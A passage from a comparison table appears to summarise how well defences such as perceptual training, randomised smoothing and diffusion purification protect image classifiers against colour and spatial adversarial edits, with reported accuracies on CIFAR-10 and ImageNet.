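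| Training on the edit itself | Weak: 6% accuracy after training on ReColorAdv | Good for that edit on CIFAR-10 (69% for hue, up to 82% for rotation with voting), less so on ImageNet (57% for rotation with voting) | No good evidence |
| Perceptual training | Some, with clean accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 | Best of 16 models against stAdv, at about half the specialists' accuracy | No good evidence |
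| Randomised smoothing | Guaranteed within the certified L2 radius | Guaranteed only for tiny edits; no good evidence beyond them | No good evidence |
| Diffusion purification | Doubtful: early results collapsed under better attacks | Reported gains against stAdv; unable to handle colour changes | No good evidence |
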